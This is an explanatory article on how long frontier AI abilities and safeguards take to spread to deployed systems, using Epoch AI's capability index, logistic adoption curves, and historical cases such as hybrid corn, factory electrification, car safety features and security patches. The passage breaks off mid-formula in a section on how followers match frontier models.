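# Diffusion lags between frontier AI and the average deployed system

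## The question and its basic terms

Diffusion is the spread of a new technology from the people who first build it to the people who use it. Most people and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) do not run the most capable models, and most of those organisations do not follow the newest safety practices. A diffusion lag is the time between something first existing at the leading edge and reaching a stated level of availability or use.

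On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI called it the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it the same day. Businesses that connect their own software to it pay $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) they send and $40 per million they receive.

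In October OpenAI gave people on ChatGPT's free plan GPT-6 Luna, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also gives OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users on all plans, which is over 1.2 billion. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described Luna as less powerful than even the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Businesses pay $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for Luna, an eightieth of Astra's price. A clinic or a bank may be further behind. Its staff may chat with whatever model an administrator has switched on, while the decision to flag a patient or refuse a loan may rest on a regression formula, a decades-old statistical technique that involves no language model.

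Suppose a regulator has the staff to examine only one of these systems closely. Whether it should pick Astra or the clinic's depends largely on how soon the clinic will be running something as capable as Astra. If that will happen within weeks, the choice hardly matters, but if it will take ten years, an assessment of Astra describes a situation the clinic's patients won't be in until then.

### Who builds, who uses

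The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. Those on sale make up the public frontier, and those their developers have not yet released make up the unreleased frontier. The installed base is all AI systems in use at a given time, of any age or type, including Luna, the bank's regression formula and a ten-year-old spam filter.

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Astra, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. OpenAI is also a deployer when it runs ChatGPT.

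How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps afterwards. People can use a closed model only through the developer's product or programming interface, so the developer can swap in a new version, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer cannot recall those copies, and users can try to remove the safety training.

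### Putting models on one scale

We need a common measure to say how far behind a system is. A single test, or benchmark, is a poor measure because one hard enough for this year's models would have been far too hard for those of three years ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which resembles one from educational testing. If students sit different exams that partly overlap, an examiner can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each exam was.

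Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores climb around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Slopes vary a lot. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

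Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, then placing everything else relative to them. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point difference is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

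Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months. Until early August 2026, the default model for free ChatGPT users was GPT-5.5 Instant, with an ECI of 143.6. The highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's list at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, that 19-point gap is about sixteen months. Release dates give about the same lag, since the frontier first passed 143.6 at the end of March 2025, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

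On 6 August, OpenAI changed the default for free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, as announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Luna has an ECI of 156.2, a level the frontier had reached in February 2026. By this measure, the change cut the free default's lag behind the frontier from sixteen months to six.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the old default. Both are right, because a system can improve a great deal and remain well behind the frontier, and its users can also lose access to an ability they used to have.

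These conversions are rough. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the three models just mentioned are each five or six points wide, which is four to six months of progress. The free user may also get less than the score suggests, since OpenAI put Luna's higher reasoning behind a separate "Think" button. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. A specialised model can score low overall and still be excellent at its speciality. The bank's regression formula has no ECI because the tests cannot be run on it. The index covers only the general-purpose language models in the installed base, so an assessor needs other measures for the rest.

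### The stages of diffusion

An ability passes through several stages on its way from a developer's computers to a decision about somebody's mortgage.

| Stage | What opens it | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | A developer has a model with the ability and keeps it in-house | The developer's testing and commercial plans |
| Released | Customers can use the ability on the developer's terms | Price, subscription plan, access rules |
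| Matched by others | Another developer offers the ability, perhaps in an open-weight model | Rivals' research and computing power |
| In ordinary use | A stated share of people or organisations use it routinely | Habit, cost, default settings |
| Built into consequential decisions | Organisations rely on it for treatment, credit, policing and the like | Validation, law, liability, reorganisation of work |

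This order is typical but not fixed. A developer can release an ability to hundreds of millions of people before any rival has matched it, and some abilities are never used in consequential decisions.

Each stage has its own lag, so "the lag" has no single value. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex brought the public frontier to an ECI level of 156 on 5 February 2026. OpenAI released a small model at the same level, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 9 July, five months later, and made it the free default after six. Epoch AI's data contain no date for when a hospital or a lender first built a model of that level into its decisions, or for the start of the process, when OpenAI first had such a model running in-house. Anyone who counts from the release date, as nearly everyone must, gets a lag that is too short by an unknown amount.

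A claim that AI spreads quickly or slowly is incomplete unless it specifies the group of users and the two events between which the lag is measured. Two people can quote lags of one month and ten years for the same model and both be correct. The time rivals and open-weight models take to catch up is only one of these lags, though it has the best data.

### The adoption curve

Ordinary use rarely arrives all at once. Adoption of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. The usual formula is the logistic function, the same one Epoch AI uses for test scores, with time in place of capability:

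A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t. K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. r sets the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. New adopters learn from existing ones, so growth is proportional to the number who already have the technology. It is also proportional to the share of eventual adopters who have yet to adopt. The curve is S-shaped because growth is slow early on, when there are few adopters to learn from, and again near the end, when few people are left to adopt.

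Suppose that 80% of banks will eventually use some AI tool, that r is 1 per year and that the midpoint comes four years after release. At release, 1.4% of banks have the tool. The share rises to 9.5% after two years, 40% after four, 70% after six and 79% after eight. Even within one stage, the lag depends on the threshold chosen. It is about two years for a threshold of 10% of all banks, four years for 40% and just over five years for 60%.

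Early adoption also poorly predicts the final level. Suppose a second tool had the same r, but a ceiling of only 20% and a midpoint at 2.6 years. One year after release, 3.8% of banks would have the first tool and 3.4% the second, a difference few surveys could detect. Yet 80% of banks would eventually adopt the first tool and only 20% the second. All forecasts of AI adoption from the first year or two of data have this weakness.

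The formula also assumes that many users each decide independently whether to adopt. This fits banks deciding whether to buy a tool reasonably well, but not what happened to free ChatGPT users in August 2026, when a single company changed a setting. With closed models, people adopt the product gradually, and the developer then replaces the underlying model all at once.

### Adopters and intensity of use

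The curve counts adopters but leaves out intensity of use, which is how much those adopters use the technology. A bank where one analyst asks a chatbot a question every month counts as one adopter, and so does a bank that sends every loan application through a model. Each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users also counts as one adopter, whether they typed one line or worked in it all week.

Adoption and intensity of use can give very different pictures of how far AI has spread. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The two can also change separately. When OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats along with GPT-5.6 Luna, it made heavier use possible without adding adopters. Intensity is often more useful for assessing risk, because a system that handles more cases has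 more chances to make a mistake.

### Capability lag and safeguard lag

Abilities and protective measures spread on separate schedules. The capability lag is the diffusion lag of an ability, such as solving a given class of computer-security tasks. The safeguard lag is the diffusion lag of a protective measure, such as monitoring for misuse or having a person review the output.

Safeguards sometimes arrive with the model. 凤凰网 reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 is better at resisting attempts to get round its safety training. Free users who received the model got that protection the same day, without doing anything. But the bank's deployer-side safeguards don't come with the model. Someone at the bank has to decide that a loan officer will check the model's refusals, train the officer, pay for the hours and keep the records. With an open-weight model, even the developer's own protections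 may be lost once someone downloads it.

A finding that "AI spreads slowly" is reassuring if it is about a dangerous ability but worrying if it is about the checks on that ability, so the two need separate measurements.

If the capability lag is shorter than the safeguard lag, there is a period in which organisations have the ability without the protection. Suppose an ability and its matching safeguard both follow the curve above, with a ceiling of 80% of banks and r of 1 per year, but the ability reaches its midpoint after two years and the safeguard after four. At year three, 58% of banks have the ability and 22% have the safeguard. At least 37% of all banks are then using the ability unprotected (the figures are rounded), and more if some banks adopted the safeguard before having the ability. By year six the gap has shrunk to 8%. A survey in year ten would show almost no gap, because both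 curves approach the same ceiling.

A long capability lag can be useful because it can give defenders preparation time, the period in which they can act on a frontier capability before it becomes available without its developer's safeguards. For instance, they might repair the software flaws that a new model can find. But the time helps only if somebody uses it, and a bank that was slow to buy the model may be just as slow to install the repair.

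People disagree about which AI systems a risk assessor with limited staff should study. Some favour the frontier, meaning the most capable models, released or unreleased, because many other systems will later be able to do what these models can do now. Others favour the installed base, meaning the systems that people and organisations already run, because those systems are affecting them today.

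## How long earlier technologies and safety measures took to spread

How much an assessor can infer about deployed systems from frontier AI depends on the length of the lag between them. The longest records of such lags come from older technologies. Economists have measured them since the 1950s for seeds, machines and networks. Their figures range from a few years to more than a century, partly because technologies differ and partly because researchers choose different events to mark the start and end of a lag.

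### Waiting for supply and waiting for users

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn. He used the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids each year in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He fitted a logistic curve to each area's data and summarized it with three numbers: the date hybrids reached 10% of their eventual share of acreage, the rate of growth, and the eventual share, or ceiling. Most of the state curves accounted for 95% or more of the variation, but Griliches advised treating that statistic with some caution because he had dropped the years below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling.

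Hybrid corn passed the 10% mark in Iowa in 1936 and eventually covered all of the state's corn land. In Georgia it passed that mark twelve years later, in 1948, and was on course to level off at 80%. At the fitted speeds, it took a little over four years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in Iowa, and almost nine in Georgia.

Most of Georgia's lag in adopting hybrid corn came before its farmers could buy suitable seed. A hybrid has to suit the local growing season, insects and diseases, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, cautioned readers to remember this before blaming southern farmers for being slow.

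Griliches attributed the delays in both the sale and the adoption of hybrid corn largely to profit. Seed companies went first to places with dense corn acreage, where salesmen could afford to call on every farm. Farmers switched fastest where yields were already high, because hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20% everywhere and so added more corn per acre on the better land. Even then, farmers were cautious, and almost none planted a whole farm with hybrids on the first try. Rural sociologists had looked instead at education, status and personality. Griliches found that an index of living standards didn't help explain the differences between states, but he conceded that poor people and poor corn land went together so closely that he could hardly separate their effects in the data.

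The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting date. In 1918, the breeder Donald Jones proposed the cross that made hybrid seed commercially practical, eighteen years before Iowa reached 10% adoption. Experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first distributed their hybrids to farmers in commercial quantities in 1933, only three years before Iowa reached that level.

### Rebuilding around the new machine

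Farmers buy seed every year, so they can switch varieties more easily than a factory owner can replace a working steam engine. The economic historian Paul David used the case of electric motors to show how much this matters. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

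David's historical account, *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), attributes the delay in electrifying factories mainly to owners sensibly keeping plant that still worked. A History News Network article on his research describes how a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with floors stacked around it and belts carrying its power to every machine at the same speed. Many owners bolted electric motors onto the old shafts and kept the belts. The larger gains came from giving machines their own motors, which let owners build single-storey plants and place each machine where the flow of materials required. Such plants appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, whose owners were putting up new buildings anyway.

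A 1910 survey asking factory owners whether they used electric motors would have counted factories that had only added a motor to their existing plant together with those that had redesigned the plant around electric power. David compared computers to electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990, though he warned against taking the comparison literally.

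### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Corn and motors are two cases from one country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships to the internet. Nobody wrote down the year in which each country began using most of these things, so they inferred it from the shape of the growth curve. Leaving out the corrections for national income, the curve is:

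log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The logarithm on the right rises steeply just after a technology arrives and flattens later, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and applied them to every country, leaving the height a and the lag D to vary by country. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

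An earlier version of Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average adoption lag at 47 years and the median at 35. The final version put the average at 45. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries explained 18%, so the technology is a better guide to the lag than the country adopting it.

These averages are less reliable than they look. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, 394 produced impossible adoption dates, more than ten years before the technology was invented, so Comin and Hobijn excluded them. The method tends to fail where records begin late or where a war or decolonisation disrupted the adoption curve. The remaining estimates are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and Comin and Hobijn thought their figures for poor countries were probably too low.

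Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measured how intensively each country used a technology. Later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and less intensive long-run use, after allowing for income, lowers it. The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

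Their main finding is about how these two gaps changed. The table applies their fitted trends to technologies invented in 1820 and in 1983, the year they give for the invention of the internet.

| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

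The lag between a technology's arrival in Western countries and its arrival elsewhere shrank from about forty years to three or four, while the relative gap in how intensively the two groups used technology more than doubled. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000, with arrival times mattering more in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth.

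They did not try to explain why intensity diverged. Their measure includes the effect of everything that limits use of a particular technology in a particular country, such as a lack of roads for cars, scarce credit or an industry lobbying against a competitor. They did check whether their correction for late arrival had produced the divergence. Without the correction, relative intensity still declined, by 0.37% rather than 0.50% for each year later a technology was invented.

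A recent update seems to point the other way for digital technology, but its mobile data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, added mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power. Developing economies were at 110% of the advanced economies' intensity for 2G networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. For personal computers and the internet, where the data are closer to actual use, they were at about 50% and 44%. The mobile figures are good evidence that networks now reach poor countries quickly, but only weak evidence that people there use them as much.

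The lags in the update also depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 and find an average lag of two years, but they date electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. The difference would be much smaller if they had dated both from the first prototype or both from the first commercial launch.

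### Is diffusion speeding up?

Comin and Hobijn found that for each decade later a technology was invented, the average lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. The logistic curve describes the number of adopters well enough, but they found that it stops fitting once the data include intensity of use, since a country can keep adding telephones or computers long after nearly every firm has one.

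Data on American households show a similar acceleration. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The time to reach the first 10% did not fall, so only the later spread from early users to the majority got faster.

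The way Epoch AI selected technologies for this fit makes the acceleration look larger than it was. It kept only those that eventually reached 70%, and its data stop in 2005, so the sample omits failures and recent technologies that were merely slow. A technology introduced in 1980 had to reach 70% within 25 years to be included, while one introduced in 1900 had a century. This produces a downward slope even if adoption has not sped up. The internet was excluded because it had not yet reached 70%. Epoch AI acknowledges a selection bias but judges that it does not substantially change the conclusions.

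Comin and Hobijn's data have a milder version of the same fault. They end in 2003, so the lag recorded for a technology from 1983 cannot exceed twenty years. But lags also fell steadily for technologies from before 1950, where the cut-off excludes much less, which suggests that much of the acceleration is real.

Past trends in how quickly technologies spread are not much use for forecasting AI adoption to within a few years. Comin and Mestieri put the average lag for the internet at six years. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, would reach the average country about eleven years before it was invented, which is impossible. If lags instead shrink by a constant percentage, as in Comin and Mestieri's fit, the lag would be eight or nine years. Epoch AI's household trend implied that ChatGPT would take about eight years to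 reach 10% of Americans. It took under two, although the trend counts households with a device and the ChatGPT figure counts weekly users.

### Safety features in cars

Researchers have paid less attention to how protective measures spread. Cars are the best-documented case because governments register nearly all of them. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body linked to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, matches registrations with records of the features each model offers. Where a feature is optional, it uses the identification numbers of cars made by 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose it. It then projects the future fleet from past sales and scrappage.

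The table gives figures from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). For stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, the institute could count only cars on which the feature was standard or optional. The other rows are estimates of how many cars actually have the feature listed.

| Feature | First model year | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Year predicted to reach 95% | Total lag |
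|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 years |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 2045 | 40 years |
| Front automatic braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 years |
| Front automatic braking with pedestrian detection | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 years |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 5% | After 2050 | Over 36 years |

How quickly a car safety feature spreads depends on how quickly old cars are scrapped. Front automatic braking was standard on 78% of new model lines in 2023, but only 28% of the cars on the road had it. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012), a Cars.com report on HLDI's earlier work, compares the number of registered vehicles in the United States, about 240 million, with the number of new cars bought each year, about 10 million. At that rate, a feature fitted to every new car from the first day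 would still take at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet.

A mandate gets a safety feature into all new cars sooner, but it doesn't speed up the replacement of older cars. The US government required stability control on new light vehicles from September 2011, sixteen years after it first went on sale, and the Highway Loss Data Institute expects 95% of the fleet to have it about 23 years after that. Automatic braking has a similar total lag, though carmakers adopted it largely through a voluntary commitment.

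Much of this lag is still a forecast, but the forecasts have been reasonably accurate so far. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* predicted that 24% of vehicles would have front automatic braking in 2023, four points below the institute's later estimate.

### From medical evidence to routine care

Doctors and health officials often repeat that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. The number comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who wrote in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* that it takes an average of 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patients. They added together stages that different researchers had measured separately, rather than following a set of discoveries for 17 years. Getting a study submitted, published and indexed took about a year and a half, and reaching reviews and textbooks took about six years more.

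They estimated the last stage themselves from nine procedures, including flu vaccination and eye examinations for people with diabetes. For each, they compared the share of eligible patients who received it with the years since its landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, which implies 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients. They subtracted the roughly six years the evidence took to reach textbooks, which left 9.3 years for the last stage.

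The 17-year figure is the time until half of eligible patients receive the care, assuming that use rises in a straight line from zero. At the same growth rate, reaching 80% would take more than nine additional years. The 14% is calculated separately, from the share of research that drops out at each stage. Most of that dropout happens before any doctor could have acted on the research.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in medical research and found that researchers had chosen such different start and end points that their results were hard to compare. A single average also hid large differences between treatments. The paper added that some delay is useful because it gives researchers time to find out whether a treatment is safe and works.

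The medical figure is therefore a much weaker measurement than the car figures, but it shows that a protective measure can take many years to spread even when there is no expensive equipment to replace. A flu vaccination needs a clinician who knows the evidence, remembers to offer the vaccine and has a system for reaching the patients who are due.

### Security patches

Software makers can send a fix to millions of machines on the day they finish it. Security researchers measure how quickly fixes spread by a vulnerability's half-life, the time until half of the affected systems no longer have it. *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (Kandek, 2009) used the security company Qualys's scans of its customers' networks and found a half-life of 29.5 days for critical vulnerabilities, about the same as in the company's first study several years earlier. The half-life ranged from 21 days in service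 industries to 51 in manufacturing, where stopping a machine to update it can mean stopping production.

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them, and about 8% remained open after a year. If each remaining flaw had the same chance of repair every day, only 1% would have been left by then. The time taken to fix half the flaws therefore reflects how fast prompt organisations patch, but reveals little about the slow ones that attackers will look for. Organisations that pay for regular scans probably patch sooner than those that don't.

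Some users update late even when one company controls both the device and its software. Epoch AI reports in a footnote that half of eligible iPhones moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 in about five weeks, but reaching 70% took about five months. Owners can postpone the update, and these figures exclude phones too old to receive it.

Software patches spread far faster than car safety features or medical treatments because nobody has to buy a new machine or learn a new procedure. The remaining delay comes mostly from testing, scheduling and neglect. Whether a half-life of a month or two is fast enough depends on how soon attackers can use the flaw.

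### What carries over to AI

Car safety features spread slowly mainly because old cars had to be replaced, but the need to replace equipment hardly affects a closed model that people use over the internet. When OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users to GPT-5.6 Luna, none of them had to buy anything. Equipment still matters for models built into cars and medical devices, and for unmaintained copies of open-weight models. Like steam engines, a bank's old regression formula may also survive because it works and the bank has organized its forms, staff and audits around it.

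The delays David described apply better to AI. A bank can give its staff a chatbot in an afternoon, but letting a model handle loan applications means redesigning the work. Safeguards that deployers implement also depend on people changing how they work, so the years clinicians take to change their routines are a more plausible guide than the weeks a software patch takes.

Mandates could work faster on hosted AI than on cars. A rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road, but the developer of a closed model can add a required protection for every customer at once. Open-weight models are like cars in this respect, because a new rule doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

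Griliches's emphasis on profit in the spread of hybrid corn suggests why AI abilities might spread faster than safeguards. A bank that buys a better model keeps the savings, but reviewing refused loans mostly benefits the applicants. Safeguards that protect whoever installs them, such as security patches, can spread within weeks. This is an inference from corn and software, and nobody has tested it directly on AI.

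The historical lags are least useful for predicting when AI will arrive in a country. Comin and Hobijn found lags of decades because ships, railways and telephone lines had to reach each place physically. Anyone with an internet connection can use a hosted model the day it is released, if the developer offers it in their country. Comin and Mestieri's other result is more relevant because it shows that a technology can arrive almost everywhere at nearly the same time and still be used much more heavily in some places than in others.

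AI models also go out of date faster than hybrid corn did. An Iowa farmer who had switched to hybrids by 1940 had most of the benefit, and later hybrids improved on it. Developers replace AI models within months, so an organisation can adopt AI, keep the model it first approved and fall further behind the frontier every year. AI safeguards can also become less effective after they are installed, because people look for ways around a model's safety training. Stability control fitted to a car in 2011 still prevents skids, but a deployer that installed a good filter two years ago may have little protection left and still count as an adopter in a survey.

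## How soon others can match a frontier model

People who want a frontier AI ability without going through the company that first built it have to wait until someone else trains a model that has it. Researchers have paid most attention to how long it takes before an open-weight model has the ability, because the original developer then can't control who uses it. Their estimates range from about two months to about a year, largely because they measure the lag in different ways.

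The leading closed developers match each other much faster. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 155.9 on the ECI. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark followed in April with 155.1. These differences are well within the margin of error.

### Why abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and the price of a given result keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what this means for leaders and followers. A developer spends i dollars on training. Its hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and its training algorithm turns the operations into performance:

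p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance, p, is a directly measurable quantity, such as accuracy on a test. Chipmakers deliver more operations per dollar every year, which raises f_h. Researchers find ways to get more performance from the same number of operations, which raises f_a. If both functions are higher than they were last year, any given budget buys more performance.

A developer can now reach last year's level of performance for less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because it lets more developers reach that level. A developer that spends the same amount as last year gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

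Their example of falling cost is an image classifier that is 93% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, while the number needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost every six and a half months. The resulting 160-fold drop over four years explains most of the fall.

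Suppose an ability appears in any model above a certain level of performance, and three developers want it: a company with a huge budget, a company with a moderate one, and an individual. The company with the huge budget gets it first. As efficiency improves, the other company can afford it, and eventually the individual can too. By then the first company has used the same improvements to build a better model, so it is still ahead.

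A little algebra turns this into a lag. Suppose a dollar of training spending becomes g times as effective each year, and a follower spends 1/R of what the leader spends. The follower matches the leader's old model after t years, when g^t = R, so:

t = ln R / ln g

At the image-recognition rates, g is about 3.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind, and one with a hundredth about three and a half years behind. These lags stay constant as long as neither budget changes and everyone gets the improvements at once.

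Leading developers have been quickly increasing their training budgets and keeping some improvements to themselves, and both make the lag longer. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

Followers can catch up more easily when useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them now brings almost no improvement, and followers have had plenty of time to catch up. A leader can still keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into products they already use.

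### Faster routes than retraining

The algebra predicts longer lags than researchers now find. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is about eleven times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150.0. If the compute needed for a given level of performance were halving every nine months, as it did in image recognition, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Either language models are becoming efficient much faster than image classifiers did, or followers are benefiting from the leaders' work beyond the progress that everybody shares.

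Other developers can get training data from a strong model through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than finding out how to produce such answers from scratch. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, using R1's output to train a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Epoch AI, the smaller model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version of the same size. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 62% at its high setting four months earlier. A rival can try the same thing with a closed model by paying for access and saving the answers, although its developer can cut off customers it catches.

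A developer can also let others match its model without training their own by publishing the weights. Users then pay only to run the model. Meta did this with its Llama models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes Llama 2, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There was then no measurable lag between the best open and closed models for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

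The lag therefore depends partly on whether companies with frontier-sized budgets choose to publish their models' weights. If one does, the lag can disappear at once. If they all keep their weights private, it depends on what developers with smaller budgets can train. Pilz and colleagues add that a government or competitor could steal the weights, which would also spare it the cost of training.

### Is the gap closing?

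How soon others can match a frontier model depends on how performance is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a frontier developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap between the two developers' scores eventually shrinks to nothing. On a score with no limit, the gap lasts or grows unless the score rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm).

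An example with invented numbers shows how one pair of models can produce both results. Suppose a task has many steps, a model is equally likely to fail at each, and one failure ruins the task. At first the follower fails at 1% of steps and the leader at 0.1%. Later both rates fall to a tenth of what they were, 0.1% for the follower and 0.01% for the leader.

| | Follower | Leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
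| Success on a 50-step task, initially | 60.5% | 95.1% | 34.6 points |
| Success on a 50-step task, later | 95.1% | 99.5% | 4.4 points |
| Task length with 50% success, initially | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Task length with 50% success, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up for users who only need 50-step tasks done, but the leader is further ahead than ever for those who want to hand over the longest possible project. Fogelson and colleagues think the same distinction applies to dangerous abilities. If harm requires only a fixed level of ability, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, many developers will eventually reach it. But the leader may keep its advantage if the harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast.

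Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, because changing the unit changes the size of a difference but not the date on which the follower reaches a given level. In the example, the follower ends up exactly where the leader started on both measures, so its lag is the same on either one.

A follower's lag in months can grow even as the gap in test scores disappears. Suppose a leader and a follower start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows ninefold each year while the follower's triples. After two years the follower is where the leader was after one, and after four years it is where the leader was after two. By then their scores on a percentage test might be almost identical, even though the follower is two years behind.

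Actual followers have not fallen steadily further behind in this way, probably because their budgets aren't fixed and they learn from the leaders. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro in April 2026 as it did for V3 sixteen months earlier.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts learning from the leader into the model directly. The follower's monthly progress is:

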